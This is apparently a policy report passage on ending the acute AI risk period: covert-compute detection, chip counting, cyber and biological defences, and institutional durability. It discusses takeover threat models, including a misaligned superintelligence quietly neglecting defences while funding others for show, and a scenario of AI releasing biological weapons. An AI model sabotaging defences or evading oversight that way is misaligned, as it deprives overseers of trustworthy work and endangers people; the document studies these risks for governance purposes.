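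Evidence from November 2026 points the other way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text after pretraining and before any later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

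The compute needed for a dangerous system is not necessarily falling seven times as fast. A model can predict better because its developers used more compute or because they used it more efficiently, and only greater efficiency helps a small covert project. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved on to bigger runs. If so, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member who thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

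Even the catch-up explanation is a problem for monitors, because it means several years of improvements can take effect almost at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an earlier example of a sudden drop in the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. A steady decline would give governments time to lower their limits, but a drop like that might not.

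AI itself may speed up the decline in compute needs. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If efficiency also improved at double speed, compute needs would fall ninefold a year, and the hundredfold drop would take 2.1 years. A treaty would stop the companies' own research, but a covert project could still use existing models as researchers. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once such models exist, governments would need more invasive controls, covering the use of AI as well as its training. Their draft does not yet include controls on use.

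Pachocki hopes that developers will agree on limits based on prediction scores, which would not go out of date as a compute limit does when methods improve. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but points out that these scores leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal prediction scores, although o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Prediction scores also cannot rule out secret development, because outsiders have to find a model before they can measure its score.

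### What outsiders can see today

No government has put a search like the draft's into force, but researchers have tried some of its methods. The best recent example is a study by the research group Epoch AI of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought commercial satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. From these they estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and so that the computers in four buildings could use 286 megawatts of power. They left out other buildings of nearly identical shape on the campus because those had far fewer cooling towers. Water vapour above one tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that the site was running.

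They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. The three buildings already operating appear to hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

It is encouraging that a small group could learn so much from commercial images, since governments have better satellites. But the 90% interval is still wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, even though Huawei describes the site in its own documents. Images also can't show what the chips are computing.

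Counting chips from the factory onwards would avoid some of these problems, but the count would have to be very exact. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the missing 5% would have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in eight hours. Present knowledge is far less exact. According to Everlyn and colleagues, published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

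Smuggling makes it harder to account for every chip. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure exceeds the central estimate for Horinger. The buyers wanted to get around American export controls, and many of these chips may be doing ordinary commercial work. But sales records list them in the wrong place or omit them, so a covert project could use them without leaving the usual purchase records.

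People can also use chips remotely from another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has remote access this year to foreign cloud computing equal to about 1 million H100s, and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Inspectors could find all these chips and still not know who was using them or for what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government should require cloud companies to identify their customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes American moves in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' outputs. If these moves succeed, fewer chips will be diverted, but Chinese companies will depend more on Huawei, whose records foreigners are less able to check.

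Huawei still produces only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI also calculates that if, in 2028, Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, as China makes for it, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These figures are reassuring about the balance of power between the US and China, but less so about covert projects, because monitors have to worry about the absolute number of chips they have lost track of. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2025 paper on AI governance warns that monitoring compute is promising now because so few companies can make the chips, but will be much less promising if the supply chain expands before monitoring is in place.

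Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist. Later evidence gives no strong reason to disagree, because a site the size of Horinger would be difficult to build unnoticed. But that evidence is of very little use for judging whether secret clusters of 1,000 chips exist.

### Developers who do not hide

A developer does not need secrecy if nobody is willing to stop it. In 2026 the most advanced known projects belong to companies that announce their models and, in Anthropic's case, sell shares to the public. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe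 its safety commitments as voluntary.

Openness also has limits. The outside evaluators who wrote METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had unusually deep access. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This commercial concern is reasonable, and governments will have similar concerns about military secrets. A treaty would need inspectors who could see secret material, and rival governments would have to accept their conclusions without seeing that material themselves.

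Developers working openly in countries outside a treaty are a further problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty relies on export controls and sanctions to prevent this, with limited military strikes as a last resort.

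Detecting a secret project does not guarantee that governments can stop it. Nuclear inspectors demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence suggested it had undeclared plutonium, but the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions. If monitors found 70% of dangerous projects and governments stopped 80% of those, only 56% of all dangerous projects would be stopped.

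Developers who release open weights, which anyone can download and run, can also make covert projects easier. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as recent Chinese models of this kind. A covert project that starts from such a model skips the most expensive and visible stage of training, so monitors might see only the later training, which can be much smaller. No treaty can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

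### What would settle the matter

The chance of a blind spot is the most important unknown in the Bayesian example, and governments could measure it with the mock forbidden projects suggested earlier. Teams would hide chips, rent computing power under false names or disguise a training run in a declared data centre, without telling the monitors when or where. If the teams ran 59 such projects and the monitors found them all, governments could be 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 5% of projects of that kind. The teams would have to invent new methods each time, and some would need a state's resources. Full-sized exercises would be expensive, but a team could hide a few thousand chips without switching them on. That would test the records and the informants, though perhaps not the satellites.

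If inspectors could account for AI chips, that would be further evidence against secret development. They would need to match factory output, including Huawei's, with chips they had physically located or seen destroyed. The number missing would have to be smaller than the number needed for a dangerous project, allowing for smuggled and rented chips.

That second number also has to be measured repeatedly. The draft already provides for tests of what models can do at different levels of training compute. A secure team could also try each year to reach a fixed level of capability with as little compute as possible, using every method known to the monitors. If the minimum stopped falling for several years, including for models that start from open weights, a search that found nothing would stay informative for longer. If it kept falling threefold a year, monitors who can reliably find clusters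 of 1,000 chips today would have to find clusters of about 100 two years from now to give the same assurance.

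## Whether defences could make dangerous AI survivable

Even if monitors cannot find every covert project, the acute risk period could end if society could stop or absorb the harm that a dangerous AI system might do. Rich cities ended their cholera epidemics by building sewers and cleaning the water, without eradicating the bacterium. On this view, declaring the period over would depend on how strong the defences are, and would not require proving that every AI system is aligned or accounting for every chip.

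### The case for building defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, and to prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority. He imagines a new virus appearing in 2042, when buildings already filter their air and pocket testers warn people if the virus is present. About 60% of people then wear a mask, or stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

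In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that the cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls over time, and that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop within a couple of years. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", because society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. If attackers will get a capability in 24 months and the defence takes 18 months to install, work has to start within six months. Better forecasts and delaying the open release of the most capable models would both lengthen the buffer.

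The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, makes societal resilience one of its four main areas, with monitoring and incident response among the topics. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a "narrow window" in which societies can prepare while the threats are still fairly limited. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes between avoiding harmful uses, defending against the initial harm and remedying its effects. For AI-written scam emails, that might mean prosecuting scammers, filtering messages and refunding victims.

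Declaring the acute period over would require a measurable threshold for when defences are good enough. The relative advantage of attackers and defenders, which researchers call the offence-defence balance, differs between computer systems and human bodies.

### Cyber defence and the PHP flaws

When somebody discovers a software flaw, defenders succeed if most systems are patched before attackers can reliably exploit it. Buterin (2025) expects defenders to succeed in the long run. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* that once everyone has excellent AI bug-finders, developers will run them before releasing any software, and attackers will find little left to exploit. He admits he is more optimistic than most security experts.

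Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested defenders in October 2026. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers find bugs in PHP, but nobody fixes them because they seem impossible to exploit |
| Earlier in 2026 | The security company Calif, using AI, builds working exploits and tells PHP's maintainers |
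| 17 October | First attempted attacks |
| 21 October | PHP releases emergency fixes, after details leak ahead of the planned announcement |
| 26 October | Decoy servers have received more than 50,000 attempts, but nobody has reported mass exploitation |
| 23 November | News of another flaw that reopens the same route |

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the PHP2Shell problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). This is encouraging, but the defenders were not fast. The bugs found in 2024 stayed in place until researchers using AI showed that they were dangerous (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Other old bugs that experts have dismissed as harmless may need a second look for the same reason. The fix also came four days after the first attempted attacks (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

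The difficulty of the attack gave defenders time. On 26 October no public exploit worked reliably on a default PHP setup, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoy servers he had set up to favour the attacker. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* adds that the security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit, which its chief executive described as working against ordinary servers under load. If he is right, the internet was safer partly because the company with the best exploit kept it private.

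The US cybersecurity agency has since confirmed some exploitation, though its extent was unclear (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). The later flaw shows that one round of fixes may not close an attack route permanently (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

Patching went less well in July for a flaw in WordPress, the website software. Searchlight Cyber, which published the advisory, held back its full account of the attack to give people time to update. Many sites updated automatically, but millions remained vulnerable, and attackers worked out the flaw from the fix. For each serious flaw, governments would therefore want to know how long the fix took, what share of systems had it after a day, a week and a month, and when a reliable exploit appeared. A fix that reaches 80% of a million servers in the first week still leaves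 200,000 open to an exploit that appears on the eighth day.

### When a discovery weakens a sound defence

Fixing software does not help if the mathematics it relies on fails. Large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so governments are moving to schemes that should resist them. In July 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, kept one such scheme, SIKE, as a candidate for further study. SIKE was based on a method that experts had been able to study since 2011. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

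A discovery can also weaken a defence without breaking it. Many of the new schemes use lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the best known attack on such a scheme takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and an AI system then finds one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. For n = 1,000, the work falls from about 10³⁰¹ steps to about 10³⁰, which is still enormous but leaves a far smaller safety margin.

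If someone discovered how to break a widely used encryption scheme, a government that had already declared its defences sufficient would have to reconsider. It would therefore be useful to measure how quickly banks, hospitals and ministries can fully replace an encryption scheme. Even a quick replacement would not protect messages that an attacker had already copied.

### Biological defence

Biology may favour attackers more than software does. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that it may be much easier to use AI to design and release a biological weapon than to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that research meant for defence can also help attackers.

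Buterin puts most of his hope in measures that work against any airborne disease, including one nobody has seen before. He estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, rapid testing and quarantine by three, and a stronger immune response in the airways by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. His estimate assumes that the measures reach everyone. The table shows what happens if each measure covers only part of transmission and the measures work independently. An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

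| Share of transmission covered | Combined reduction | New infections per case, if 3 without defences | If 15 without defences, as with measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At 80% coverage, these measures would stop a disease about as contagious as early Covid-19 but not measles. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that spreads well despite them. The share of schools, trains and hospitals with the equipment in working order is therefore a much better sign of readiness than a laboratory result for one air filter.

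Defence also depends on how quickly an outbreak is detected. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in 30 days. Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome about a month after the first known patients fell ill, and regulators authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccines nearly eleven months after that. A biological weapon designed to spread without early symptoms might go unnoticed for longer, because nobody would go to a doctor. Monitors would have to look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in air or sewage, which Buterin points out cannot be done with ordinary PCR tests because they detect only known sequences.

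Toner also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers refuse to sell the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The share of orders screened can be a misleading measure of this defence, because even if suppliers screen 95% of orders, an attacker needs to find only one supplier that fills orders without screening them. A better measure is how often authorized test buyers can get disguised dangerous sequences from at least one supplier.

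There may not be much time left to prepare. Toner judged in 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If such buffers usually last a couple of years, this one could end in 2027.

### MIRI's objection

Scher and colleagues think better defences are worth having but will not be enough. They expect AI to make some attacks cheap and practically impossible to defend against, possibly including biological ones. Superintelligence might also enable new kinds of weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to stop. If there were ten potentially catastrophic technologies, each with an independent 80% chance of being defensible, the chance of defending against all ten would be only 11%.

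They also argue that defence can win in the end and still arrive too late, because AI that can attack critical systems may exist before AI has secured them all. Yudkowsky doubts that people will prepare in time. He asks why, when cases of chatbots encouraging delusions appeared, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of them.

The best reply is that the acute risk period concerns existential catastrophe, and an attack can succeed without causing one. Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity could probably survive malicious people misusing AI, even if this led to unprecedented disasters. Buterin adds that imperfect defences can deter an attacker who already has a lot to lose, since an attack that even partly fails could bring retaliation.

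Buterin also accepts that defence needs time. If liability laws proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. He and MIRI therefore disagree less about whether to slow down than about whether defences could one day make it safe to end the slowdown.

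### Whether defences would hold against a misaligned superintelligence

The discussion so far covers only attackers whom defenders can roughly match. Toner does not claim that her strategy covers AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue more generally that as AI becomes arbitrarily powerful, the safety mechanisms that restrain it must become arbitrarily reliable.

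Buterin addresses this case in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. He objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are today. If the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

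His defences work only if local authorities that the superintelligence does not control run physical security, the superintelligence cannot disable all their systems by hacking, and it does not persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. He grants that defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of the rest.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack. But he argues that if every superintelligence is misaligned, including the ones that design the defences, they could fund many protective projects for show and quietly neglect those that would stop a takeover. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that even thousands of AI companies might not provide independent protection, because they would train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

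In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thinks people might notice the sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts this evidence would persuade enough people to act, since honest experts also disagree about priorities. He concedes that the comparison might work if everyone at the company already distrusted the AI and cared about building defences.

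They also disagree about how far behind the defenders can be. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be fatal, while Davidson thinks it could be acceptable because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

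Kokotajlo has the stronger argument if every leading system is misaligned, because people cannot rely on those systems to build their defences. Defence is more promising when a trustworthy system is nearly as capable as the dangerous one. Defending against superintelligence therefore still requires at least one aligned system near the frontier, though not every system has to be aligned.

### What would settle the matter

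Researchers could measure the tolerable lag directly for cyberattacks. They could build realistic copies of hospital and power company networks, let the newest AI attack them, and give the defenders models that are three, six or twelve months older. If the defenders held out even with models twelve months older, and rivals stayed within three months of the leader, Buterin's position would look much stronger. They would have to repeat the test with each generation, because AI may improve more in three months in 2027 than it did in 2025.

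Biological defences need different trials. Health agencies could add a harmless but unfamiliar genetic sequence to the sewage of randomly chosen cities, without warning the people who monitor it, and count the days until somebody reported the sequence. They could also compare infections in buildings with and without the new equipment, then check how many buildings still maintained it several years later.

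To test for sabotage, one team could have an AI design a defence with a hidden weakness, and another team could use a different AI to try to find it. If reviewers usually missed such weaknesses, or if defenders failed with a lag of only three months, ending the acute period would again depend on verified alignment or an enforceable halt.

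## Whether the institutions that hold risk down will last

An enforceable halt works only while somebody enforces it, and the same is true of chip inspections, incident reporting and independent audits. If a government declares the acute risk period over because these arrangements keep the risk low, it is also predicting that they will keep working, or that people will quickly replace any that stop.

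The simplest forecast gives an institution the same chance of failing every year, so the survival formula used earlier for catastrophes also applies here. At 2% a year, an institution has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. For a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, its yearly chance of failing would have to be about 0.2%. A monitoring agency that people need for ten years, until researchers solve alignment, is therefore far more likely to last as long as it is needed than one that must hold back superintelligence for generations.

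An institution can also fail without a catastrophe following, so how quickly it is restored matters as much as how often it fails. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is practically zero while an agency works and 2% while it does not, and that the agency again has a 2% chance of failing each year. Over fifty years, the total risk of catastrophe is about 26% if nobody ever restores a failed agency, 8% if restoring it takes five years, and 2% if it takes one year.

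### How long organizations and constitutions have lasted

The record of past international organizations gives a starting value for f. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded at least 561 international organizations that had three or more member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of these (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. The 218 include organizations that merged, were replaced by a successor or showed no activity for ten years.

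The 39% covers both old and young organizations, so the share that ended in a particular decade is a better guide to the yearly rate. The table converts some of these shares to yearly rates and adds a figure for national constitutions.

| Group | What happened | Average yearly rate | Chance of lasting 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International organizations in the 1980s | 5% ended in the decade | 0.5% | 77% |
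| International organizations in the 1990s | 18% ended in the decade | 2% | 37% |
| International organizations in the 1940s | 29% ended in the decade | 3.4% | 18% |
| National constitutions since 1789 | 19% reach the age of 50 | 3.3% | 19% |

The rate at which international organizations ended was more than six times as high in the 1940s as in the 1980s, so a long forecast depends heavily on whether the great powers stay at peace. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organizations end considerably less often than minor ones, and that 21 major ones have ended since 1815.

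The figure for constitutions comes from *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), which traced 792 constitutional systems up to 2006. It counted a constitution as ended if a government suspended it, or replaced it without following its amendment rules. Its statistical model allows for the 192 still in force. Half of all constitutions end by age 18, and 19% reach 50, although another passage in the paper gives 25% for that share. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes lower yearly risks from the same team's later book, peaking at about 2.7% at age 15. Those risks are hard to reconcile with the book's finding that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, because even a constant yearly risk of 2.7% would give a median lifespan of 25 years.

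Counting closures can also misrepresent how often institutions stop doing their job. Nearly half of the 218 defunct organizations merged or had a successor, so some of their work probably continued. But many organizations that still exist do very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) found that about 52% of international economic organizations since 1950 were functioning, 10% were essentially dead and 38% were "zombies". A zombie AI monitor could be more dangerous than a closed one, because governments might keep relying on it.

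### What became of the arms treaties

A moratorium would also resemble the treaties in which great powers agreed to limit their own weapons. Finke reviews several of these treaties in an appendix.

| Treaty | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Warships of the main naval powers | Several parties broke its terms or its spirit. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. |
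| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | It is still in force, with about 190 members. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003. |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | American and Soviet missile defences | It had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. |
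| START (1991) | American and Soviet nuclear forces | The Soviet Union soon collapsed, and later treaties took over. Russia suspended its part in the last of them, New START, in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. |

The three agreements among great powers lasted between 14 and 35 years, counting START and its successors as one. None of them ended because the danger had passed. Finke chose these treaties because they resemble an AI agreement, and there are too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, MIRI's draft agreement would at first depend on the United States and China in much the same way.

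Membership does not guarantee compliance either. No country has ever left the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports the more hopeful result that organizations tend to survive when the dominant power in their region leaves, and that many such powers later return. This is less comforting for AI, because an agreement that survived an American withdrawal would no longer cover the country with the most advanced models.

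### The short record of AI institutions

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its concerns to concentrate on crime and national security. That June, the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with resisting burdensome foreign regulation. The centre is now called CAISSI, its third name in three years.

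Its leadership has been even less stable. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of the parent agency stepped in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, Congress started asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some think the closer ties to the White House described earlier could bring it more prominence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

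Company commitments have proved fragile too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, it might only let less careful ones take the lead.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter,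 he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

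Both national institutes still exist, which gives about six institute-years without a closure. By the formula used earlier for quiet years, that record is compatible with a yearly closure rate as high as 39%. Changes in what the institutes do are more informative. Anyone who had based a declaration on the American centre's published tests would have lost that evidence in 2026, even though the centre stayed open.

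### What makes an institution durable

A forecaster can start from a base rate of failure of around 2% a year and adjust it for the institution's design. Organizations tend to last when all their members gain from the work and few gain by leaving. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived both world wars. Of the 47 international organizations that existed in 1914, 31 outlasted the First World War and its aftermath, and the survivors had on average twice as many members as the rest. Technical organizations tend to last longest, while security organizations do worse. Organizations are also most fragile in their first few decades. A new AI inspectorate run by two rival powers would therefore probably be less likely than average to last. Recruiting more members might help, but size may be partly a result of durability, since successful organizations attract members.

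Independent income can protect an institution from a hostile government. The Danube Commission, which European powers founded in 1856 to keep the river open, collected dues from ships, could borrow on private markets, and lasted until 1939. An AI inspectorate could similarly charge a fee on each advanced chip, so that no single legislature could close it by cutting its budget. It would also need good staff. Gray finds that organizations stay active when their secretariats can act autonomously and attract talented people, but recruiting will be difficult for a public body that competes with AI companies for researchers.

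Redundancy helps if the institutions fail for different reasons. An agency that runs for fifty years on average before failing, and then takes five years to restore, is out of action about 9% of the time. Two such agencies that fail independently would be out of action together about 0.8% of the time. But a war or a change of government could disable both at once, so the second agency should have a different funder and be based in a different country.

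Enforcement is harder, because no outside police force can make a powerful government obey. Elkins and colleagues argue that constitutions hold when enough people agree on what counts as a violation and expect others to resist it too. Clear written rules make this easier, so a numerical limit on compute has an advantage over a requirement of "due caution", because everybody can see when somebody has exceeded it. The White House accord of September 2026 lacks this support. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, and ABC News adds that the government has not said how it will check whether they comply.

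Flexible rules also last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, against 13% for one that is hard to amend. However, their measure counts a constitution as surviving even if an amendment removes an important protection. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used amendments to lift limits on their own re-election. An AI treaty could similarly stay in force but lose its effect if its members kept raising the compute limit, so they might make inspection methods easy to update and the main prohibition hard to change.

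### Whether states would choose to keep a moratorium

Enforcement matters less if every member would rather stay in. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to find out when this would be true of a moratorium on superintelligence. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.)

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is ruinous for both. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival who stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control is worth −C to each side. A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by switching to racing. For equally capable states, this requires

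C ≥ [W / (2(1 − s))] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] − 1,

where s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85) and σ measures technological uncertainty, which makes the race harder to predict. The table applies the model's formulas to four cases.

| Case | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A mutual race stops being stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
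| Smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Less predictable race (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| As the first case, but racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first case, a pause can hold if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, pausing and racing are both stable because each state does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust and inspections. Above 8.9, each state would do better to pause even if its rival raced. Most people would consider extinction far worse than that, so in practice a pause depends on whether governments believe the 15% figure.

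The last row suggests that partial success in safety research could break up a moratorium while the danger was still high. A government that puts C at 2 would keep to the pause while racing carries a 15% risk, but would leave once research had cut the risk to 5%. A moratorium is also harder to sustain between unequal rivals. If one state had a 73% chance of winning when both paused, then in the first case the state behind would keep to the pause only if C were at least 2.8.

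Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and they point to the AI institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. The later history of those institutes weakens this evidence. Their model also treats the choice as a single decision, as they acknowledge, while real governments would face it again after every election. The United States holds at least twelve presidential elections in fifty years. If each brought a 5% chance of withdrawal, the country would have only a 54% chance of staying in through all twelve.

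### Institutions that last too long

Advanced AI could also make institutions too durable. Institutions change partly because officials retire, successors reinterpret the rules, and soldiers or police sometimes refuse orders. A government that staffed its agencies with AI systems could copy the same loyal official indefinitely. It could also use AI to watch for opposition and punish it without the cooperation of many people.

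This could make a moratorium very reliable. An institution with a 0.001% chance of failing each year has a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years. But the same technology could preserve a dictatorship, or a well-meant rule that later generations have good reason to reject. If that permanently destroyed humanity's prospects, it would be an existential catastrophe, so a very low failure rate isn't enough to make an institution safe. People would need to keep a real ability to replace its leaders and change its rules, and AI enforcers would have to obey such changes even when the current leaders objected.

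This danger depends on alignment, because AI officials could reliably preserve a government's rules, good or bad, only if they were well aligned. A government that relied on AI to guarantee a lasting halt would therefore have to solve part of the alignment problem, which the halt was meant to give people time to solve.

### Testing institutions before relying on them

Before a declaration, governments could agree on what counts as failure for each institution that keeps the risk low. For an inspectorate, it might be losing access to a major developer, leaving a fifth of its technical posts empty, or going six months without publishing results. Governments could then record how often each failure happens and how long repairs take. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly failure rate is below 2% would take about 150 institution-years without a failure, such as fifteen institutions over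 ten years. That estimate would be too optimistic if all fifteen depended on the same few governments, because they could fail together.

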